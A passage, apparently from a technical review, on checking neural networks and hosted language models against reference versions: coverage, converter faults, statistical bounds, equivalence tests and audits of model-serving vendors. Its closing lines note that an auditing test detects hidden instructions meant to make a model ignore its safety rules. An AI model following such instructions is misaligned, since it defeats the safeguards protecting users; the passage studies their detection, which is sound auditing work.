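The more important question is whether suites with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that generating tests to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects and produced less natural inputs. Sun and colleagues reached high coverage and found many pairs of similar images that the network classified differently. But their tool searches for new images near known ones, where such pairs may be common regardless of coverage. A fair comparison would use suites of the same size with different coverage.

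Supporters of coverage have two main replies. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, argue that testers should count learned features, because a single neuron has no clear meaning. They use statistical methods to summarise each layer by a few features, divide each feature's range into intervals, and generate tests for intervals and combinations that existing tests have not reached. In one illustration, six two-valued features summarise a digit classifier with more than 5,000 neurons. This gives testers fewer and probably more meaningful things to cover, but the features come from the training data, so the count omits any feature absent from that data.

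Berthier and colleagues give the other, more modest reply in their tutorial, noting that practical tests are almost never exhaustive but that industry relies on them even where formal verification is available. On this view, coverage helps a tester decide where to look next. That use is reasonable, but high coverage should not count as evidence that two models agree.

Ordinary code coverage still matters for the software around the network. Two of the bugs that EMERGE missed were in code branches that the test inputs never reached, and a coverage report would have shown the gap.

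### Faults in converters and optimizers

A faulty conversion tool may crash, or it may produce a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers. Only a comparison of outputs can reveal the second kind of failure. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined 200 reported problems with tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. A third of the failures produced models that gave wrong answers, and about three-quarters of the defects were in the step that translates individual operators.

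In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) made such comparisons for the ONNX Optimizer, which rewrites a model to make it smaller or faster, for example by merging two operators. They optimized 130 public models and ran each one before and after. The optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model in 12 cases, and the outputs changed in 34. The outputs changed for 30 percent of the classifiers, while text models were largely unaffected. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown.

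The figure of 34 may overstate the effect on users. For classifiers, the comparison covered the ranking of several top labels, so a swap between lower-ranked labels could count as a change even if the prediction stayed the same.

Testers can also generate artificial models designed to trigger a compiler's optimizations. In two weeks, the tool described in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) found 56 new bugs, 40 in the compiler TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of them and fixed 24. The generator must produce valid models, because a compiler rejects invalid ones, and avoid values that overflow, because infinities can't be usefully compared.

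Rane's perfect results for 32-bit conversion contrast with these figures, but they cover five popular models converted with the documented settings and exclude conversions that failed to build or load. Rane also found five defects in the converters, including two where the export finished normally and the failure appeared only when another program tried to load the file. Common models may now convert reliably while unusual ones still expose faults. Bug counts also depend on how hard people search, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user will meet a fault.

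### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Once a tester has a counterexample, they can find where the models diverge by running both on that input and comparing the output of each layer. If the differences after the first four layers are 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.3 and 0.5, the third layer is the most likely source of the error. The difference at the fourth may be the earlier error passing through. To check, the tester feeds the reference's third-layer output into the candidate's fourth layer. If the result matches the reference's fourth-layer output, the candidate's fourth layer is correct on that input.

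*FetaFix* (Louloudakis, 2023) automates this approach for converted image models. It compares the layers' outputs, ranks the suspect layers and tries repairs, such as copying the original weights back. It identified 755 potential faults and repaired 462, which fixed or greatly improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions.

Layer-by-layer comparison is harder after optimization, because a merged operator may have no counterpart in the original model. Louloudakis and Rajan therefore tested the optimizer's individual steps, called passes. When an optimized model behaved differently from the original, they applied each pass separately to the original and compared the results. They traced faults to 9 of the optimizer's 47 passes. Testing passes separately can miss a fault that occurs only when two of them run together.

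Some disagreements have no single cause. Rane looked for the source of changed decisions in ONNX Runtime's 8-bit models by restoring one type of operator at a time to floating-point arithmetic. No single type corrected more than 61 percent of the changed decisions. For DeiT, restoring the additions corrected 55 percent, but just rebuilding the model with different calibration samples corrected 46 percent. When many small rounding errors cause the changes, there is no bug to fix, so developers have to change the number format or the calibration.

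### Auditing a model without a given reference

Sometimes a tester has no trusted version of a model to compare it with. A hospital, for instance, may be offered a network that predicts patients' risk of death, but not the data its developers used. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether language models could audit such networks by building their own reference.

Liu and Yang trained a network with 209 weights, using only simulated patients, to predict death within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. In the training data, they under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4 percent of patients. The network understated this group's odds of death by a factor of about five, so a patient with a true risk of 50 percent would get a prediction of about 17 percent.

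GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, was given a tool for running calculations on the network and asked to find groups with unexpectedly high or low predictions. It chose an additive model as its reference. In such a model, each characteristic raises or lowers the risk by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. GPT-6 Astra fitted this model to the network's predictions for an artificial population and looked for groups where the two models' predictions differed.

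Astra found the affected group in all six runs and placed the age boundary almost exactly. In three of those runs it had access only to the network's predictions, and it did as well as when it had the weights. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained with correct records.

The false alarm shows the weakness of this kind of reference. For patients with a very low value on one laboratory test, the network's predictions did depart from an additive model, but risk factors for real diseases can also have joint effects that aren't additive. A disagreement with the chosen reference is therefore a reason to investigate, and someone with medical knowledge or better data has to decide whether it is an error.

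A conventional script did nearly as well in under a second. It searched all combinations of up to three yes-or-no characteristics, with an optional age limit, and reported women farmers over 70. Liu and Yang had designed the search knowing what kind of group they had hidden, whereas Astra had to design its own. Another script, which used a decision tree, missed the group. The networks were small and the hidden bias was simple, so these results do not show how well either approach would work on a model trained on real patients' data.

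## What a sample of passed tests shows

To estimate how often a candidate disagrees with the reference, a tester needs inputs drawn at random. A deliberate search can find disagreements but doesn't show how common they are. If the candidate passes every random test, the tester can calculate an upper limit on its disagreement rate.

### From passed tests to a limit

Suppose a candidate falls outside the tolerance on a share p of inputs. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, it passes 100 tests in a row 37 percent of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence against a 1 percent failure rate. It passes 299 in a row less than 5 percent of the time.

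By the usual convention, n passes without a failure rule out a rate of p or more at 95 percent confidence if

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
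| 1 in a billion | About 3.0 billion | About 4.6 billion |

The 95 percent describes the method, under which a candidate with a rate of p or more has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The probability that this particular candidate's rate is below p also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent. If the tester considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, 2,994 passes would give a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

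### When some tests fail

A few failures don't refute a claim that a model matches its reference on a certain share of inputs, but they raise the upper limit on the failure rate. With k failures in n tests, the exact upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5 percent of the time.

| Failures | Upper limit after 1,000 tests | Tests needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
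| 0 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6,294 |
| 5 | 1.05% | About 10,510 |
| 10 | 1.69% | About 16,960 |

A tester who also wants a lower limit allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end of the interval, instead of 5 percent at one end. Ten failures in 1,000 tests then give an interval of 0.48 to 1.83 percent for the failure rate.

The tester must fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose someone plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and continues to 4,742. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent.

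Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution and justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). When no test fails, this interval runs from zero to zero, even though passing a sample of tests doesn't prove that the models never disagree. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for small test sets and recommends more suitable standard methods or Bayesian ones.

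### One failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If each test is a complete flight, ruling out a higher chance requires about 3 billion flights without a failure, which would take a single copy of the system 3.4 million years.

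Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same point by calculating that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Testers can run a neural network much faster than real time, and a reference supplies the expected outputs automatically. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so if failures are independent, the requirement is a failure rate of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 10¹⁵ passed tests, or 34 years even at a million tests a second.

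The argument applies to extreme requirements, but a limit of 1 in 1,000 is easy to establish for most networks, provided the tests meet the assumptions behind the calculation. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

### What the calculation assumes

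The tester must draw the inputs independently. Suppose they take 3,000 frames from 30 video clips, 100 from each. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a candidate may pass or fail a whole clip at once. The 3,000 passes then count as only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Taking one frame from each of 3,000 unrelated clips avoids this. Benchmark questions can have the same problem, for example when several concern one passage of text. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* notes that such correlations are common in tests of language models.

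The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the candidate will receive in use. Suppose the candidate passes 3,000 tests on daytime pictures, but a fifth of the pictures in use are taken at night, and it disagrees with the reference on 5 percent of those. Its disagreement rate in use is then at least 1 percent, ten times the 0.1 percent limit from the tests. To avoid this, the tester can sample from recent records of use, or test day and night pictures separately and weight the results by their shares of use. If the tester cannot sample some kind of input, they have to assume that the candidate may fail on all of it. When such inputs make up 1 percent of use, the limit rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

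Finally, developers must not have used the test inputs to improve the candidate. Suppose it disagrees with the reference on 1 percent of inputs, and tests on a sample of 3,000 inputs find 30 failures. The developers retrain it on those 30 inputs, run the same tests again and find no failures. If the retraining corrected its outputs only on those inputs, the candidate will still disagree with the reference on about 1 percent of inputs in use. Each new version therefore needs a new sample.

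Picking the best of many builds causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer makes 20 builds that each differ from the reference on 1 in 1,000 inputs, and tests each on its own sample of 2,995 inputs. The chance that at least one build passes every test is 64 percent. The developer can test the chosen build again on new inputs, or divide the 5 percent allowance by 20, which raises the number of tests to 5,989 per build.

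Butler and Finelli used data from another experiment to examine whether developers could avoid retesting by extrapolating from earlier fixes. One program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

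### Why the results of a search don't count

Inputs found by adversarial search, like Rane's images near a decision boundary, usually fail far more often than inputs in ordinary use. A filter can also raise the failure rate without looking at the candidate. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a language model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Switching to a 4-bit version of the model changed whether the answer was right on 20.55 percent of the full set of 12,032 questions, and on 31.09 percent of the 6,807 they kept.

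The filter suits its purpose of detecting a loss of accuracy with fewer questions, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help to show which model is better. But the higher figure is not an estimate of the rate on the full set.

An unsuccessful search for a failing input can't count as a series of random passes. Each step depends on the last, so a million steps may all stay in one small part of the input region.

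Testers can still concentrate on difficult inputs if they know what share of use those inputs make up and weight the results accordingly. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are difficult, and random samples show a disagreement rate of 25 percent among these and 2 percent among the rest. The overall rate is about 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.3 percent. An adversarial search doesn't show what share of use its inputs represent, so testers can't weight its results this way.

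### Why finding no difference is not enough

A small test can easily miss a large difference in accuracy between two models. Finding no statistically significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models are equivalent, though people often conclude that it does.

A standard significance test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the two models are equally accurate", and rejects it if the results would be unlikely if it were true. The significance level, usually 5 percent, is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false by a stated amount.

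Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose that, out of 50 questions, six are answered correctly only by the reference and two only by the candidate. If the models were equally accurate, each of these eight questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and six or more would favor the reference 14.5 percent of the time. The candidate's score is 8 points lower, but the difference is not statistically significant. With only 50 questions, the test would detect a true 8-point loss less than half the time.

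An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. epiR's *Sample size for a parallel equivalence or equality trial, binary outcome*, a help page for a statistics package, compares the null hypotheses used in clinical trials. Applied to two models, they are:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The models are equally accurate | Their accuracy differs |
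| Equivalence | Their accuracy differs by at least the margin | It differs by less than the margin |
| Non-inferiority | The candidate is worse by at least the margin | It is worse by less than the margin, or better |

The most common equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests (TOST) against a margin that the tester has to choose before the experiment. One test has to rule out that the candidate is worse than the reference by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that a candidate passes at the 5 percent level exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

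Two models can be significantly different and still equivalent within a margin. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, points out that data can reject both null hypotheses, either one or neither. Kübler and colleagues' results include an example of rejecting both. When they stored part of the working memory of a 70-billion-parameter language model in 8-bit numbers, its accuracy fell by 0.29 points, which was statistically significant. Their published standard error gives a 90 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.52 points, well inside a margin of 1 point. The same change lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.79 points, with an interval of 0.48 to 1.10, so that model would fail at a margin of 1 point and pass at 2.

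The upper limit from passed tests already puts the burden of proof on the candidate, because the tester assumes a disagreement rate of p or more until the results rule it out. It also bounds how often the candidate and the reference disagree, which an equivalence test on accuracy does not.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Suppose two models are each about 80 percent accurate, and a tester scores them on separate sets of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the measured difference. Even if both models score exactly 80 percent, their true accuracies could plausibly differ by almost 5 points.

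To show equivalence within a margin m, the tester needs a much smaller standard error. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a website for planning clinical trials, gives a formula for two separate groups. For two models with accuracy a, it is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² × a(1 − a) / m².

For a 5 percent significance level, z₁ is 1.645. For 90 percent power, z₂ is also 1.645. Two equally accurate models can fail the test because either one happens to score higher, so each direction gets half of the allowed 10 percent chance of failure. With a = 0.8 and m = 0.01, the formula gives about 34,600 questions for each model.

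If both models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores and an easy one raises both, so this variation largely cancels. The number of questions is then

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m²,

where d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. If two models with 80 percent accuracy made unrelated mistakes, d would be 32 percent and sharing questions would not lower the number. A compressed model usually makes many of the same mistakes as its original, which makes d much smaller. Singh measured typical values for compressed models on several benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These give the following numbers for a margin of 1 point and 90 percent power:

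| Models compared | d | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes, both 80% accurate | 32% | 34,600 |
| Compressed and original, median on MMLU | 14.0% | 15,200 |
| Compressed and original, median on GPQA | 4.8% | 5,200 |
| Very close copy | 2% | 2,200 |

GPQA is the harder benchmark, but needs fewer questions because compression changes fewer of its results.

Singh's table gives 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, for a margin of 2 points and 80 percent power. These numbers are too low, because the formula allows a 20 percent chance of error in each direction, which reduces the actual power to about 60 percent. Halving that allowance, as Shieh does for equal means, raises the numbers to about 3,000 and 1,040.

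These figures assume that the models are equally accurate. If the candidate is really half a point worse, only half of a 1-point margin remains. For d = 5 percent, the test needs about 17,100 questions instead of 5,400.

Most published evaluations are too small to show whether two models are equivalent or different. Singh tested 1,398 comparisons of older models for equivalence within a margin of 2 points. Of these, 4.9 percent passed, 26.5 percent showed a significant difference, and 69.2 percent did neither. Among 309 comparisons of newer models, 17.2 percent passed and 77.7 percent did neither.

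### How often and how badly

A limit on the disagreement rate does not limit the size of a disagreement. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05. One candidate exceeds it on 1 in 1,000 inputs, but never differs from the reference by more than 0.06. Another exceeds it on 1 in 10,000 inputs, but is then off by 100. The second has the lower disagreement rate but could do far more damage.

For some uses, developers only need to know how often the model disagrees with the reference. If a photo program suggests labels and a person corrects them, each mistake takes about the same work to fix, so the disagreement rate determines the total work. If a network controls an aircraft, a nuclear reactor or the dose of a drug, one large error can cause a disaster, so the developers also need a limit on how large an error can be.

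If a tester measures the differences on 2,995 random inputs, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 new inputs will produce a difference larger than the largest one measured. They can't say how much larger, so the largest measured difference is not an upper limit for all inputs.

A proof of ε-equivalence limits how far the model's output can differ from the reference's for every input in the region it covers. For networks too large for a proof, engineers can add a simple program that restricts the output to a safe range. With a dosing network, for example, the program would cap the dose the pump delivers at a fixed maximum, whatever amount the network recommends. The limit on the severity of an error then depends on this program, which is small enough to check thoroughly.

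### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a random sample to calculate a threshold that new errors will rarely exceed. For two models, it works as follows:

1. Draw n inputs from a stated distribution and measure the difference between the models' outputs on each. These are the calibration inputs.
2. Sort the differences and take the k-th smallest as the threshold.
3. The difference on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. It is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1).

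With 999 calibration inputs and the 990th smallest difference as the threshold, this probability is 99 percent. The method requires no assumptions about how the models work or how their differences are distributed. But the 99 percent is an average over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low.

A stronger guarantee also limits the chance that the sample was unlucky. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a verification tool that offers this kind of guarantee for networks too large for an ordinary proof. They used it to check three properties of TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, over small regions of inputs. The tool first searches at random for a counterexample. It then trains a simpler model to imitate the network, works out which outputs that model can produce, and enlarges this set to allow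 for the imitation errors measured on calibration inputs. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, the tool reports that the property holds.

All three properties passed, in about two minutes each. The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9 percent confidence over the choice of calibration inputs, the enlarged set contains the network's output for at least 99.9 percent of new inputs from the sampling distribution.

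Each check used 9,230 calibration inputs, the same number that the calculation for passed tests gives. If the error exceeded some threshold on 1 in 1,000 inputs, a sample of 9,230 would contain at most one such input just under 0.1 percent of the time. A tester can therefore use the second-largest error in the sample as the threshold.

The guarantee applies to each property separately. If someone checked all 72 properties in the benchmark this way, the chance of at least one unlucky calibration sample could be as high as 7 percent.

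Tumlin and colleagues note that the enlarged set may miss the outputs of some inputs, so a property can pass even though a counterexample exists. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from the tester's distribution over a small region, not inputs that an attacker chooses, and it doesn't show how the network handles the images it will receive in use.

A conformance tester can get a similar guarantee without a simpler model, because the tester can run both the reference and the candidate. The tester draws 9,230 inputs from records of use, measures the difference between the models' outputs on each, and takes the second-largest difference. With 99.9 percent confidence, the models differ by no more than this amount on at least 99.9 percent of inputs from the same distribution. On the remaining inputs, the difference could be any size.

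## Checking a served language model against a trusted copy

A customer of a hosted language model usually sees the text of its replies, but often not the probabilities. The replies are random samples, so two correct copies of a model can answer the same question differently. A single mismatch doesn't show that the served model differs from the trusted copy, so the tester has to compare patterns across many replies from both models.

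The weights are also only one part of the service. Between a request and its reply, the server takes four steps:

1. It joins the conversation into one long text with a prompt template, which adds markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
2. It runs the model on this text to get a probability for every possible next token.
3. It draws a token at random, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the reply is complete.
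4. It separates the reply into an answer for the user and any tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as search the web.

Quantization changes the probabilities in step 2. Faults in the other steps can ruin a reply even when the weights are exactly right.

Two common settings control the random draw. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first to 87 percent. At temperature 1 with top-p at 0.8, the server drops the third token and draws from the other two with probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. A host that ignores the requested settings therefore samples from the wrong distribution even if its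 weights are correct.

### OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so any company can host them. The models need unusual handling. Their prompts must follow a format called harmony, and if a model calls a tool partway through its reasoning, the server has to feed the reasoning back to the model along with the tool's result. The weights also come in a 4-bit format that hosts have to adapt existing software to support.

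OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* describes a compatibility test for hosts and their customers. The test sends requests that should lead to tool calls, then checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the server's replies have the right structure. To pass, a server must have no invalid requests and score over 90 percent on both pass@k and pass^k.

The guide doesn't define these two scores. In common use, pass@k is the share of tasks that succeed at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that succeed in all k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and pass^k is sᵏ. With five attempts, this gives:

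| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 98% | Almost 100% | 90.4% |

A server that fails half the time can therefore pass a test that uses only pass@k. The pass^k requirement is much stricter because pass^k measures whether tool calls work reliably.

OpenAI warns that the compatibility test is largely a smoke test, a quick check for major faults, and doesn't guarantee that the server runs the model accurately. OpenAI therefore recommends running benchmarks too, and supplies the scripts it used on its own reference implementations. The scripts run each problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, 16 times and each GPQA question eight times. A server that passes the compatibility test and gets scores "similar" to OpenAI's is probably correct.

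The word "similar" doesn't specify a tolerance, and even two identical servers can get noticeably different scores by chance. The 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so 16 attempts at each give 480 answers. If both servers are 90 percent accurate, their scores could differ by almost 4 percentage points.

### Moonshot's checks on Kimi vendors

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, develops the open-weight Kimi models and sells access to them. It built its first test because Kimi K2's performance varied between vendors, and customers had no easy way to check it, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The test sends a fixed set of requests to a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls with those from the reference, Moonshot's own service.

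One score measures whether the vendor's model calls tools on the same requests as the reference. Precision is the share of the vendor's calls that fall on requests where the reference also made one. Recall is the share of the reference's calls that the vendor matches. The agreement score, known as F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The evaluation toolkit EvalScope includes the test, and its documentation page *k2 verifier* gives an F1 of 0.73 as a rough acceptance threshold. The reference calls a tool on about 32 percent of requests. A vendor that called a tool on every request would have a precision of 0.32, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.49, so it would fail.

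A perfect score is unrealistic, because the reference may call a tool in one run and not in another, even on the same request. Suppose it always calls a tool on 1,000 requests and does so half the time on another 600. Two runs would each make about 1,300 calls, but only about 1,150 would fall on the same requests. The reference would then score 0.88 against itself. A vendor's score is easier to interpret when compared with 0.88 than with 1.

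F1 doesn't measure which tool the model called or what inputs it gave. A separate schema check partly covers this by counting the calls that comply with the request's list of available tools and required input formats. The check doesn't detect wrong content in a correctly formatted call, such as the wrong search term.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six checks, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes:

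| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Confirms that the vendor enforces the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Tests in five minutes whether the model can read text in images |
| MMMU Pro | Tests how the server prepares varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Uses long answers to reveal memory bugs and damage from quantization |
| K2VV ToolCall | Applies the F1 score and the schema check |
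| SWE-Bench | Tests the model as a programming agent |

Vendors must pass the first check before going on to the benchmarks. This check, described in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, sends requests with altered settings, such as a different temperature, which the vendor must reject. A vendor that lets customers choose the temperature therefore fails, even if its default output is identical to Moonshot's.

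Moonshot's own service scored 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on the vision part of MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME. The AIME score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces its standard error to about 0.4 points, so a vendor scoring two points lower would stand out. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The SWE-Bench check isn't public because it depends on a separate test environment.

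When users reported odd benchmark scores, Moonshot AI traced many of the cases to misused sampling settings. It then found a large gap between another company's service and its own on one benchmark, and further tests showed such gaps were widespread. Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, so it gains if customers distrust them. Publishing the tests reduces this conflict of interest because vendors can run most of them themselves.

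The tool-call check is also limited because it runs only with the model's reasoning mode off, as Fireworks AI, one of the vendors, points out in *The Benchmark Gap*. Fireworks saw most tool-call failures only after several rounds of reasoning and tool use.

### A debugging case: Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's first test on the serving program vLLM and got a much worse result than Moonshot's service. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The same model on vLLM made only 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer traced the failures to three faults in the software around the model.

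The first problem was in the prompt. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to it. The engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent it straight to the model, which removed most of the failures and showed that the fault was in how vLLM handled the template. The template needed an option telling it to add the marker that opens the model's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function names explicitly. The function did not name this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error message.

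The next fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call with no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, but the template was written for plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt as programming code.

The last problem was in the parser. Kimi's tool calls should carry labels of the form "functions.search:2". If earlier messages came from another system and used labels such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied that format. vLLM's parser could not read these labels and discarded otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting the labels in earlier messages before passing them to the model.

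Moonshot corrected the template, which fixed the first two faults and made the faulty labels less common. The number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (971 in the post's text and 1,007 in its table). The F1 score reached 0.84, above the threshold of 0.73.

But only 76 percent of the calls passed the schema check. The model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the names of unavailable tools, but vLLM had no equivalent.

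A tester therefore has to say whether the standard is the published model or Moonshot's complete service. Even after the fixes, vLLM running the right weights could not match the service because it lacked the Enforcer. The complete service is the more useful standard for a customer whose program depends on valid tool calls, but it would be unfair to treat the remaining gap as evidence that a vendor changed the weights.

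### Model equality testing

Developers' suites check particular tasks, while statistical tests compare the full range of replies and can also reveal changes that don't affect a benchmark score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether replies from a service and a reference could come from the same distribution, using only text from each. The reference can be a copy of the public weights or the same service at an earlier date.

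Their test first measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity of two reference replies, plus the average similarity of two service replies, minus twice the average similarity of a reference reply and a service reply.

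Suppose the prompt is "Name a color." The reference returns "red" and "blue" equally often, while the service returns "red" 90 percent of the time and "blue" otherwise. Two reference replies match with probability 0.5, two service replies with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if the distributions were the same.

In a real sample, the estimate is rarely zero, so the tester pools all the replies, divides them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the estimate each time. If fewer than 5 percent of these random divisions give an estimate at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the claim that the distributions are the same.

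Comparing tokens position by position can miss differences. If the reference answers AA or BB equally often, and the service answers AB or BA equally often, each letter is equally common in each position and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this measure because more sensitive ones need far more replies.

The simulations used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies to each. At the 5 percent significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It detected every replacement by an unrelated model, but only about three-quarters of replacements within the Llama family.

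In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models and flagged 11 as differing from the original. Each test cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power to detect quantization in a smaller model stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, about what chance would produce. A median over several models and kinds of change therefore doesn't show how well the test will work for a particular model and change.

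### The rank-based uniformity test

If testers have a copy of the original model, they can use its probabilities to judge how typical each reply is. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this with ordinary user questions:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the service once.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every reply. At each token, rank all possible tokens by the probability the local copy gives them, and take the logarithm of the chosen token's rank. The score is the average of these logarithms.
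4. For each prompt, find the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply. Break ties at random.
5. Check whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For example, if the three tokens in the service's reply rank first, first and fourth, the reply's score is (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46. Suppose the local copy's scores on this prompt are 0.20, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.75. The service's reply scores higher than three of the four, so its share is 0.75.

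If the two models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the shares should be spread evenly. The shares bunch near 1 if the service picks unlikely tokens too often, and near 0 if its temperature is set too low.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching. Sort the n shares from smallest to largest and call them r₁ to rₙ. The statistic is

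1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, the ideal shares are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5 percent limit of about 0.45, so the test rejects.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They varied this proportion from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the test's power over the whole range. With 100 requests to the service for each test, the averages were:

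| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 8-bit versions of the three | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit quantization. The rank-based test was much better at detecting hidden instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, averaging 0.86 to 0.90.

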